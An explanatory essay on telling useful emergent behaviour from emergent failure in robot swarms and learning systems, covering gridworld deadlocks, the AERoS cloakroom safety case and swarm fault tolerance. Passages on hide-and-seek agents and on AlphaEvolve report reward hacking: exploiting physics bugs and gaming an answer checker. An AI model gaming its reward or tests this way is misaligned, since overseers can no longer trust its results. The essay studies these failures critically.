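# Telling intended emergence from emergent failure when one mechanism produces both

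## Why one mechanism gives both useful and harmful emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody separately programmed or trained any part of it to produce. A flock of starlings wheels and splits without a lead bird, and an ant colony finds food efficiently although no ant has a map. Engineers seek the same effect in robot swarms, which are large groups of fairly simple robots that act on what they sense nearby and on messages from their neighbours, with no central controller. Something similar happens in general-purpose AI models. A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and after that training it can generate code and write in almost any style.

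The case for swarms rests largely on their ability to cope with breakdowns. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, argue that robustness is inherent in the design, because the robots are interchangeable and no single controller's loss would stop the rest. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) adds scalability and flexibility as advantages, and lists environmental monitoring, disaster response and extraterrestrial exploration among the uses. However, Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment when they wrote, and Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, blame the shortage of deployments on the difficulty of predicting what a swarm will do. General models are attractive for their breadth. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI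 Finds A Way*, attribute abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated to the scale of the models and the range of their training data.

Winfield and colleagues write that an emergent property of a conventional system is a bug to fix, while in a swarm it is the property the designers want. Swarms and models still have bugs, though, and Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, counts unforeseen hardware and software failures as an undesirable form of emergence. Intended emergence is emergent behaviour of the kind people built or adopted the system to provide, even if they did not foresee its details. Emergent failure is emergent behaviour that violates what the system as a whole had to do or avoid. Both can come from one mechanism, meaning the interaction rules, learning process or learned representation that generates the behaviour. When they do, removing the mechanism removes the benefit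 along with the harm.

### What it takes to predict emergent behaviour

The definition of emergence that matters most for prediction comes from philosophy. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts and a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". The parts fully determine the property, but the only way to learn the outcome is to step through the process or watch it happen.

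Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, changes unpredictably and produces smaller patterns that travel across the grid. Nobody can tell by inspecting the rule whether it will grow forever. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, a later paper by Bedau, reports that growth stops after 1,103 steps in simulation.

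The later paper also shows that a few experiments can reveal a system's general behaviour without a derivation. If survival requires exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few small stable or blinking shapes. If birth and survival both require exactly two, a chaotic mixture of living and dead cells spreads from nearly every start. Predicting the exact shapes still requires running the system from each start. The original game has no such typical outcome, and changing one cell can change everything that follows. A hundred good runs are therefore strong evidence about a mechanism with a typical outcome but weak evidence about one that is sensitive to small differences, even though their rules may look equally simple.

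Fromm sorts emergence into four types by the feedback between parts and whole:

- Nominal emergence covers machines such as clocks, where each part has a fixed role. The result is predictable but brittle, since one broken part can stop everything.
- Weak emergence covers flocks and ant colonies, where the group also influences its members. It is predictable in principle, though not in every detail.
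- Multiple emergence involves many feedback loops, often with learning and adaptation, and Fromm classes it as chaotic or unpredictable.
- Strong emergence is unpredictable even in principle. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in current science.

Robot swarms mostly fall under weak emergence. Fromm divides weak emergence into stable cases, where feedback damps disturbances, and unstable cases, where feedback amplifies them. A price bubble that grows because buyers imitate one another is an unstable case.

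Researchers on language models use "emergence" differently. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) find it applied both to sudden jumps in ability as models grow and to any ability that a model wasn't explicitly trained to have. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A follow-up study found that some abrupt gains became gradual under a more continuous score, though other researchers dispute how general this result is.

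Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where a system absorbs structure from a complex environment. This distinction is more useful to an assurer, the person who must vouch for the system. A swarm running a short hand-written rule is near the knowledge-out end, while a language model is plainly knowledge-in. An engineer can read the swarm's rule and still not know what the swarm will do, but the language model has no short rule to read.

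### How far it depends on the observer

Bedau's definition does not depend on what anyone knows. If a shortcut exists, the property is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found the shortcut. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, disagree, using the example of six objects moving evenly around a circle. The objects might be parts of one rigid body, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, or separate objects carried along by the same outside force. They might be robots that turn one way when a sensor detects another robot and the other way when it does not, which produces a circle although no robot has instructions to make one. Or they might be robots whose controller is designed to keep them spaced around a target. An observer who sees only the positions cannot tell these cases apart, so whether they call the circle emergent depends on what they believe is producing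 it.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Bedau grants that weak emergence comes in degrees and is relative to a choice of levels (what counts as a part and what counts as the whole). Once someone fixes the levels and knows the true rules, his question has an answer. Vega and Nowzari describe an observer who doesn't know the rules. An outside inspector is normally in that position and, with a large neural network, the developer often is too.

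The label matters less to an assurer than the fact that identical behaviour can have different causes. Systems that behave alike in a controlled setting can behave differently once something disturbs them. The robots with the sensors can lose their shape because one failed to detect another, but the merry-go-round cannot fail this way. An observer who sees a system behave well therefore learns little about how it will behave elsewhere without also knowing something about the mechanism.

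People can judge a behaviour to be a *failure* only against a requirement they have stated. A robot that hits a person has failed whether or not anyone was surprised, and whatever type of emergence produced the behaviour.

### Same rules, different result

Let *m* be the mechanism and *c* the conditions (the surroundings, the load, the number of agents and any faults). The system produces a behaviour *b* = *F*(*m*, *c*), and if Bedau is right, often the only way to work out *F* is to run the system. Let *R* be the set of behaviours that meet the requirement. An emergent failure is a *b* outside *R*. The same mechanism gives both good and bad results when *m* stays fixed and either a change in *c* moves *b* outside *R*, or people judge the same *b* by a different *R*.

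*R* has to describe the whole system. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers can specify each robot in the ordinary way, but the swarm's emergent behaviour determines how well the system performs.

Flocking robots follow a rule such as "stay near the group but not too close to your neighbours". This rule keeps them together on open ground but can make them jam in front of a narrow doorway.

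The best experimental evidence comes from Vega and colleagues, who kept the sensor-driven circling rule fixed while varying the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of the sensor's view. Under this rule, each robot drives forward at constant speed and turns one way or the other depending on whether its forward-facing sensor detects another robot. They ran ten simulations for each combination of settings. They counted the result as "milling", a rotating circle, only if the robots kept moving at the set speed and the farthest robot from the group's centre was less than 1% farther out than the nearest. The one rule produced six qualitatively different outcomes, including a stable circle, a lopsided ellipse, a clump of colliding robots, and a group that broke into fragments. In their plot of sensor width against the number of robots, the circle appeared only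 in a narrow band.

Six small, real wheeled robots held the circle, as the simulation predicted. With seven robots and every other setting unchanged, the simulation still predicted a stable circle, but the real robots formed one that slowly fell apart. This was a small laboratory test of one very simple rule, so the numbers will not carry over to other swarms, but it isolates the effect of adding a robot because the rule stayed the same. A different rule, meant to spread robots evenly over an area, worked in every trial with real robots, which suggests that some mechanisms are much more sensitive than others.

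Faults can have the same effect as the extra robot. Healthy robots may stop making progress because a failed neighbour holds them back, even though each is still following its rule correctly.

The same behaviour can count as a success or a failure depending on the standard used to judge it. Vega and Nowzari point out that their six circling objects meet the definitions of both milling and even spacing. This behaviour would satisfy a customer who wanted evenly spaced robots but not one who wanted them to stay in place.

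The gap between standards does more damage in learning systems, because training pushes behaviour toward one standard while people care about another. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. It may learn to put things away or to hide them in the wrong cabinets and under tables, and either behaviour earns the reward. They argue that the same optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and harmful exploits. Their best-known example of a breakthrough is a move by AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go, in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked so wrong that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped win the game, so surprise is a poor test for failure. The paper's evidence is 26 anecdotes picked because they are striking, which show that such behaviour occurs across many branches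 of machine learning but not how often.

### Three places to act

If *b* depends on *m* and *c*, an assurer can change the conditions the system runs in, limit the behaviour it may carry out, or change the mechanism itself. Rewriting *R* does not fix harmful behaviour, because it changes only the verdict on that behaviour.

The least invasive option is to restrict the conditions: the operator leaves the mechanism intact and agrees to run the system only where its good behaviour is reliable. However, swarms and general models appeal to people partly because they cope with situations nobody planned for, and every restriction takes away some of that advantage.

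Restricting behaviour means letting the mechanism run and intervening when it moves towards harmful behaviour. This keeps more of the benefit, but it requires recognising the problem early enough to stop it.

Changing the mechanism addresses the source of the behaviour, but it is the hardest of the three options to do precisely. Bedau's variants of the Game of Life differ from the original rule by only a neighbour or two, yet their global behaviour is unrecognisable. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, has a similar problem, because narrow training on bad examples can produce broad misbehaviour. Some arguments hold that no method could fully separate good emergence from bad, even in principle. These arguments affect how much an assurer can promise, but they do not make the three options useless.

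*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) quotes an international standard that defines assurance as the planned and systematic activities that give adequate confidence that something will meet its requirements. A behavioural envelope is the set of states or actions within which a system may behave freely. A fallback is a simpler, better-understood behaviour that takes over near the envelope's edge. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) uses civil aviation guidance to derive a mechanism that bounds a drone swarm's behaviour in a similar way, though its safety argument is so far theoretical.

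A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports whether a stated property holds, fails or is still undecided. In the outdoor trials of *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), checks running on the swarm detected all 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and the robots avoided every collision. How well the checks worked depended heavily on the hardware. A shield blocks or replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions, and is computed from a model and a safety requirement.

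The assurer first states what the whole system must do and avoid, and the operating conditions in which those requirements apply. The assurer then searches for the points where good behaviour turns bad, and afterwards sets the envelope, the fallback and the monitoring for the system in use. A system that learns also needs a shield, or training that shapes what it generalises. Abeywickrama and colleagues set out a comparable sequence for swarms in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, design of the emergent behaviour, verification and deployment. Their worked case is a public cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets. Its stated conditions include a dry floor sloping no more than 20 degrees and at most four objects, robots included, per square metre. If the team finds a problem late, it returns to an earlier stage. At deployment the team keeps a log of the ways it expects real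 use to differ from the tests.

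## Stating what the whole system must and must not do

An assurer can pass every robot in a swarm and still know little about whether the swarm is safe. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, therefore ask about each kind of harm twice, once for the individual robot and once for the group. Their main example is a hypothetical swarm of 100 small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour. One robot is too small to damage a boat, but all 100 gathered in one spot could. Similarly, warehouse robots could avoid every collision and still block an exit together. A requirement that rules out such harm has to describe the group, because no single robot causes it.

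### When every part passes and the whole fails

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a definition. They treat a specification as a test that behaviour either passes or fails. Each agent has a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Let *V* be the verdict of the test, *π*₁ to *π*ₙ the policies of the *n* agents, and *π* their joint behaviour when they run together. A property of the system is emergent when

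*V*(*π*) ≠ *V*(*π*₁) ∧ … ∧ *V*(*π*ₙ)

where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is true only if every agent passes on its own, so the definition picks out cases where the verdict on the whole differs from the combined verdict on the parts.

The results for individual agents and for their joint behaviour can differ in either direction. If every agent passes and the joint behaviour fails, the result is an emergent failure. If some agents fail alone but the joint behaviour passes, the group has done something its members could not, which is usually why people wanted a swarm. For example, six robots can surround a target when one alone cannot. Altmann and colleagues focus on emergent failures.

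They also take the inequality to show that the joint behaviour is more than a sum of its parts, but the inequality can also hold when the behaviour is only a sum. Suppose a platform can hold 100 kg and four 30 kg robots drive onto it. Each robot passes the test alone, but together they fail because they weigh 120 kg. Bedau would not count this as weak emergence, since anyone can predict it without a simulation. An assurer still has to catch it, because the platform would collapse. The definition therefore works better as a description of what part-by-part checking misses than of what is hard to predict.

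Designers rarely apply one test to both an agent and the whole system. They begin with a global specification (what the whole system must do) and derive a local specification for each agent, usually by choosing what it can observe and what it is rewarded for. Altmann and colleagues point out that this involves two approximations. The local specifications only approximate the global one, and each agent's policy only roughly meets its local specification. The second occurs in nearly all software and machine learning. The first produces emergent failure, because agents that meet their local specifications perfectly can still collectively fail to meet the global one. This assumes that the global specification is right, and Altmann and colleagues concede that it rarely is.

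### Two agents on a grid

Altmann and colleagues demonstrate the problem in two gridworlds, which are simulated maps made of squares. Each contains two agents that lose 1 point for every step and gain 50 for reaching a target. The global specification is to collect all the targets in as few steps as possible. One pair of agents uses a route-finding algorithm, and another pair is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. In both cases the designers prepare each agent without regard to the other, then run the two together. A factory that buys robots from different vendors could easily do the same.

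In the first gridworld, coins lie along a quarter circle. The left-hand agent starts equally far from the top-left coin and the bottom-right coin, so its choice between them is essentially random. If it heads for the bottom-right coin, the second agent gets there first because it started closer. The left-hand agent then heads for the next coin, is too late again, and continues this way for the rest of the run without collecting anything. In the five-coin example, the second agent collects every coin, and the run takes 20 steps.

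The second gridworld has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, which each agent must pass through to reach its target. Both follow their shortest paths, which are equally long, so they arrive at the doorway together and neither can get through. They stay there until the program stops the run at 30 steps.

The repairs changed the local specifications and left the global one alone:

- For the learning agents in the coin world, the researchers changed how an agent measures its distance to a coin. If the other agent is in the way, the distance to that agent is now added to the length of the path. This adds 4 steps to the left-hand agent's estimate for the bottom-right coin and sends it to the top-left one instead.
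- For the planning agents in the coin world, they made the cost of a step vary slightly from row to row, which breaks the tie between the two coins.
- For the learning agents at the doorway, they added an extra square that one agent must visit first whenever the two are equally far from their targets. This costs it two steps and lets the other agent through.
- For the planning agents at the doorway, they distorted the step costs more heavily, so that the cheapest route for one agent goes around the middle of a room.

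With the coin repair, the left-hand agent collects the two top coins and the other agent collects the remaining three. Of 20 randomly generated layouts with 2 to 12 coins, 15 showed the trailing behaviour, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, both agents now reach their targets. The learning agents take an average of 13 steps and the planning agents take 16.8.

Some of these repairs are more convincing than others. The new distance measure gives an agent information about the other agent, so it might work on untried maps, though it can fail when two paths cross only just before a coin. The extra square and the distorted costs look more like patches for one map. In every case the researchers had to see the failure before they could fix it, and the definition gives no method for finding the next failure.

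The coin world also shows why a specification needs numbers. "As few steps as possible" is a goal, but an assurer can't pass or fail a system on it without a threshold. The doorway deadlock would fail under any threshold, but if the threshold were 25 steps, the 20-step run would pass even though one agent did nothing useful.

### Requirements for a robot cloakroom

AERoS, a six-stage process, is one attempt to write down such numbers for a whole swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning and applied it to a cloakroom swarm. They argue that existing standards for service and industrial robots cover the individual robot but not the safety properties that emerge in a group.

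In the first stage, the team identifies hazards, such as a blocked escape route, and describes the room, the robots' sensors, the information a robot can get from its neighbours, and the result the swarm is supposed to deliver. The team also traces how one robot's fault could affect its neighbours and then become a hazard for the whole swarm. The resulting safety requirements don't depend on which algorithm the robots will run.

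The second stage makes the requirements specific. The table lists some of the examples from AERoS and whether an assurer can judge each one by looking at a single robot.

| Concern | Requirement | Judged on |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one high-impact collision (above 0.5 m/s) in a day without faults, and fewer than two in a day with faults | Whole swarm |
| Blockages | Under 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery site, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds | Whole swarm |
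| Speed near staff | Below 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a trained worker | Each robot |
| Speed near visitors | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of an attendee | Each robot |
| Encounters | Robots come within 2 m of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds, counted across the swarm | Whole swarm |
| Requests for help | Fewer than five robots ask a trained worker to intervene at the same time | Whole swarm |

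If every robot obeys the speed limits, so does the swarm, but the swarm can break the limit on encounters even when each robot behaves reasonably. Ten robots that each pass a person once in 1,000 seconds have already broken it, and none of them can detect this without information from the others.

AERoS sets separate requirements for normal operation, for operation with faults, and for the worst acceptable case. One of the fault requirements is that high-impact collisions rise by less than 0.1% when half the robots lose half their wheel motors. This would be very hard to test because the swarm starts from fewer than one such collision a day, so a 0.1% rise would be less than one extra collision in 1,000 days.

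A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a 3D simulation of their 4 m by 4 m laboratory. The simulation left out the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. This omission is important because the speed limits near people depend on that location data.

The third stage covers data and testing. The team decides which faults and surroundings the tests must include, how often to repeat the tests, and exactly what the terms mean. For example, a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. The team also limits the information a robot can use, so that a design can't succeed in simulation by relying on information a real robot wouldn't have. In the cloakroom, robots can exchange data only within 5 metres.

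In the fourth stage, the team designs the behaviour of the individual robots by hand, by imitating nature, or by automated evolutionary search. They test how well the design performs, such as how many jackets the swarm delivers. In the fifth stage, they test it against the safety requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend physical or simulated trials for wheel faults, which are hard to model mathematically, and a probabilistic model for the limit on stationary robots. In the sixth stage, the team puts the behaviour on the real robots and tests them in realistic situations, with a way to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency.

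### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. AERoS builds one from argument patterns, which are templates that state a claim and leave gaps for the evidence. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. At the end of each stage, the team fills in that stage's pattern with the documents it has produced, and the six completed arguments form the safety case.

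The claim that the swarm won't block the cloakroom would be supported by an argument from each of the six stages. The first would show that the team identified blocked routes as a hazard, and the second would explain why limiting stationary robots controls that hazard. The third would justify the choice of tests, the fourth would record how the robots' rules meet the limit, the fifth would present the verification results, and the sixth would show that the real robots behave the same way. This structure helps a sceptical reviewer find the weak step. For example, if limiting stationary robots does not keep the routes clear, even flawless test results would not support the claim.

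The paper prints only the first of the six patterns and leaves a worked example of the whole process to future work. It therefore explains what a swarm's safety case should contain but does not show that a team can complete one or that a regulator would accept it.

In a follow-up study that takes parts of the process further, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) put five robots in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square and marked out a red zone in front of the fire exit, with an amber buffer around it. No robot was allowed in the red zone, and at most one in the amber zone. The swarm broke the fire-exit requirement in both of the team's simulators and with real robots. In five real trials lasting 200 seconds each, a robot was in the red zone for 73 seconds on average.

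The paper presents these as emergent behaviours that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone, which is hard to accept for the red zone. The robots wandered at random while avoiding obstacles, and the tape on the floor had no effect on them, so it would have been surprising if they had stayed out. The global specification mentioned the fire exit, but the designers had not included it in the local specifications. The researchers suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the door and adding a rule to keep away from it. This should work for the red zone, because the swarm stays out if each robot does. The amber zone is more difficult because it allows only one robot, so a robot has to know where the others are before it can obey the limit.

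### When a requirement measures the wrong thing

The limit on stationary robots is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about, which is whether routes are blocked and jackets arrive. A robot standing still is not a problem in itself.

The 10% limit is stricter in a small swarm than it looks. In a swarm of five, one robot is 20% of the total, so a single robot that pauses for more than 10 seconds breaks both the 10% limit and the looser 20% limit that AERoS also lists. Under the 10% limit, a swarm needs at least 11 robots before even one may wait outside the delivery site.

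Waiting can help a crowded group. If either agent in the doorway gridworld had waited a moment, both could have got through. In *Collective clog control*, Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in fire ants, which dig tunnels barely wide enough for two-way traffic. Over 48 hours, between a fifth and a third of the ants never entered the tunnel. Others often turned back without soil, particularly when the digging site was crowded.

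Aguilar and colleagues then tried these habits on digging robots. When four robots all went straight back to dig after each load, they jammed the tunnel. The group dug more if some robots entered less often than others, or if robots turned around when they failed to reach the digging site within a set time. Entering less often made jams less frequent, and turning around made them shorter. Groups of up to three robots cleared their jams quickly whichever habits they followed, so these habits matter mainly once a space gets crowded.

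Conditions in a tunnel differ from those in a cloakroom, and the AERoS limit exempts robots waiting in the delivery site. But it would still penalise a robot that queued at the entrance to a narrow aisle or stood still while a visitor sorted out their bags.

The proxy also fails in the opposite direction, since a robot that shuffles back and forth all day passes the stationary test even if it does no work. In the simpler of the two cloakroom simulators, Abeywickrama and colleagues found that robots were avoiding things more often than they were searching for items, picking them up or dropping them off. They warn that this could lead to livelock, where every robot keeps moving but no work gets done.

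A better requirement would be written in terms of the harm itself, for example that no escape route may stay blocked for more than a few seconds and that every jacket must arrive within a set time. This is harder to check because someone has to track the routes and the jackets, whereas a robot can time its own pauses. A rise in stationary robots is still a useful warning sign, but someone should look at what the swarm is doing before judging that it has failed.

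### When good and bad strategies earn the same reward

In a system that learns, the reward is itself a proxy, and training optimizes it much harder than a human designer would. A classic example is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

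The agents learned to use the objects anyway, because each team kept creating new problems for the other. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

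The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it across the arena to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground, and if the agent was gripping the box underneath it, the box moved too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the shelters but not the surfing, and OpenAI says it did not know that its environment supported some of these strategies.

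Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted behaviours, along with hiders that escaped from the arena behind a shield of boxes and agents that exploited errors in the simulated physics. The same training process produced both these behaviours and the tool use that pleased the researchers. The reward depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider, so a seeker that climbed a ramp and one that surfed over the wall earned the same +1.

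As with AlphaGo's strange move, surprise was a poor guide to whether the behavior was a failure. In one variation of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. This astonished the researchers, but the strategy did not depend on any flaw in the physics.

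Whether surfing was a failure is debatable. The researchers penalized agents for straying too far outside the arena but did not require them to move in physically realistic ways. Surfing is a clever trick in a computer game but useless to anyone hoping to train skills that carry over to real robots. To decide which description applies, we need a requirement that the reward left out.

Current AI systems have the same problem. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite computer programs, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the ones that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from using it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for most of them and beat it for several. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search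 exploited gaps in the program that checked its answers. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is positive everywhere, and the checker tests it at a thousand points. A search that is good at raising its score may find a function that dips below zero between those points but still gets full marks.

Researchers can't tell from the high score alone whether a solution is a discovery or an exploit. In mathematics, they can sometimes settle the question with a proof. For the finite field Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof covers every case, not just the ones AlphaEvolve tried and was scored on. Assurers of robots and general-purpose models seldom have anything as conclusive, but they can at least judge the system by a test it was not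 optimised to pass. This precaution is especially important because a model that learns to exploit its reward may go on to misbehave in other ways.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

An assurer can write the requirements as a list of forbidden outcomes or as a list of permitted ones. The choice matters most for behaviour that nobody thought of, which a forbidden list allows and a permitted list rules out.

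If the hide-and-seek researchers had written a permitted list at the start, then going by their predictions it would have included running, chasing, hiding and building shelters. It would have ruled out box surfing, but also the hiders' legitimate response of locking all the boxes. A forbidden list would have allowed both, at least until somebody noticed the surfing and added a rule against it. Forbidden lists therefore leave room for unforeseen good behaviour but also let in some unforeseen bad behaviour. For swarms and general models they are usually the better choice, since a strict permitted list rules out the unforeseen good behaviour in advance.

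Some requirements must also state what the system has to achieve, such as returning every jacket by the end of the event. A list of prohibitions is not enough, because a swarm that never leaves its charging station will not hit anyone or block the fire exit. The roadmap *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama et al.) describes a self-driving car trying to cross a market square full of people. The safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, which may take all day in a busy market, whereas a human driver would creep forward.

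Prohibitions also depend on assumptions about the surroundings. The roadmap gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller from this rule alone will report that none exists, because the rule doesn't exclude the possibility that a wall moves and hits the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay still, which a human engineer would never have thought to mention, solves the problem.

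No one can list every possible harm. If a behaviour missing from the list could seriously injure someone, a list of permitted behaviours is worth using despite its drawbacks. A cloakroom team might reasonably decide that a robot within 3 metres of a visitor may only stop, back away or follow a marked lane, but may choose its own route everywhere else.

AERoS already combines the two approaches, though it does not describe them in these terms. Most of its limits on behaviour are prohibitions, which leave the swarm free to fetch jackets in unplanned ways. Its conditions on the floor and the density of objects work more like a permitted list, and AERoS gives no assurance about other surroundings. This division is sensible because an operator can inspect the floor before the doors open but can't write down every good way to fetch a jacket. However, the team must know in which surroundings the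 swarm's behaviour stays acceptable.

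## Finding the conditions under which good behaviour turns bad

Besides the surroundings, the number of robots in a swarm and the number that have broken down can change while it is working. To test swarms' reputation for coping well with both changes, Bjerknes and Winfield disabled robots on purpose in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They found that the rule holding their swarm together could also stop it.

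### A group that finds a light no robot can locate

The swarm consisted of ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots made for teaching, which had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. Each robot followed three rules:

- If another robot or an obstacle comes too close, turn away from it.
- After 2.5 seconds without such an avoidance manoeuvre, turn towards the centre of the group.
- When the beacon is visible, start avoiding other robots from slightly farther away.

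Each robot emits 80 infrared flashes a second and has sensors around its body that detect the directions of other robots' flashes, which it uses to estimate where the centre is. The beacon sensor is designed to detect only whether the beacon is visible, not its direction or distance. Robots at the front block the view of those behind.

No robot can therefore steer towards the beacon by itself, but the group can, because the robots that see the beacon are mostly along the group's front edge. They turn away from their neighbours sooner, which tends to push them forward, and the second rule then draws the others after them. Two or three robots are too few for this to work, and in the experiments it took at least five. Bjerknes and Winfield chose the task because the behaviour they wanted exists only in the group.

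### What one stalled robot does to the others

If a robot loses all power, it stops moving and flashing, and the others drive around it like any other obstacle. If its infrared sensors fail, it may wander off, and the swarm carries on with one robot fewer. The dangerous case is when only a robot's motors fail. It stands still but keeps flashing, so its neighbours still include it when they estimate the centre of the group. Whenever a neighbour has gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding anything, the stalled robot helps to pull it back.

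The attraction that holds robots back when a neighbour stalls also keeps the swarm from scattering and draws the rear of the group after the front. Deleting the rule would free the robots from their stalled neighbour, but they would no longer stay together as a swarm.

In *Safety in Numbers* (2005), Winfield and Nembrini had predicted this for a related swarm that used radio. They used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method, to judge how each of six possible robot faults would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot stayed in place while remaining in contact with the others. Total breakdown, the worst fault for an individual robot, was the least serious for the swarm.

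Bjerknes and Winfield measured the difference by timing how long the swarm took, after a failure, to get its last moving robot clear of the failed ones. They called this the self-repair time. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm. They ran each case ten times.

| Failed robots | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
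|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One, completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two, completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One, motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 s (only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon) | not reported |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, well within the variation between runs, but one stalled robot more than doubled the time the swarm took. With two stalled robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the stalled ones. In one run with a single stalled robot, the swarm broke free after about 700 seconds but left behind a healthy robot that kept circling the stalled one.

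### How many robots have to keep working

The usual argument for a swarm's reliability treats the robots as spares for one another. If any single robot can do the job, and each fails with probability *p*, the whole swarm of *N* robots fails with probability *p*ᴺ, which is tiny. One robot can't do this job, though. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore used a *k*-out-of-*N* model, in which the swarm works as long as at least *k* of its *N* robots do. The probability that it is still working at time *t* is

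*P*(*k*, *N*, *t*) = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*, where *r* = e^(−*t*/*M*)

Here *M* is a robot's mean time to failure, *r* is the probability that a given robot is still working at time *t*, and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. The formula assumes that robots fail independently and at a constant rate.

Suppose a swarm of ten robots runs for 100 minutes, and each robot has a mean time to failure of 480 minutes. Each robot then has a probability *r* = e^(−100/480) ≈ 0.812 of still working at the end, so on average nearly two will have failed. If the swarm needs only one working robot, it fails about once in 18 million runs. If it needs five, its reliability is about 0.995. If it needs nine, its reliability is about 0.41, the sum of the probabilities that all ten still work (0.125) and that exactly nine do (0.288).

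These calculations use the same robots, failure rate and running time, and differ only in *k*. The value of *k* isn't on a robot's data sheet because it depends on how the group reacts to a failure. If failed robots simply drop out, *k* should be five. For stalled robots, Bjerknes and Winfield set *k* at 90% of the swarm, because ten robots always got past one stalled member but often failed to get past two.

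The 480 minutes is also a rough figure, taken from a two-year record of 13 robots from three manufacturers. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that their e-pucks failed more often because of the battery connector. At 12.4 cm a minute, a swarm of ten robots would cover only about 12 metres in those 100 minutes.

The figure of 0.41 is too pessimistic in one respect. It includes every robot that has failed since the start, although the swarm usually leaves a single stalled robot behind within about 15 minutes. The swarm is in trouble only if more robots stall before it has escaped from the earlier ones.

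### Why adding robots can make a swarm less reliable

More robots mean more spares, so a larger swarm ought to last longer. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that their swarm does the opposite. Larger swarms of this kind move more slowly, with a speed of

*v* = *C*/√*N*

where *C* is a constant. They also take up more room. If the robots form a disc of constant density, its diameter is

*d* = *D*√*N*

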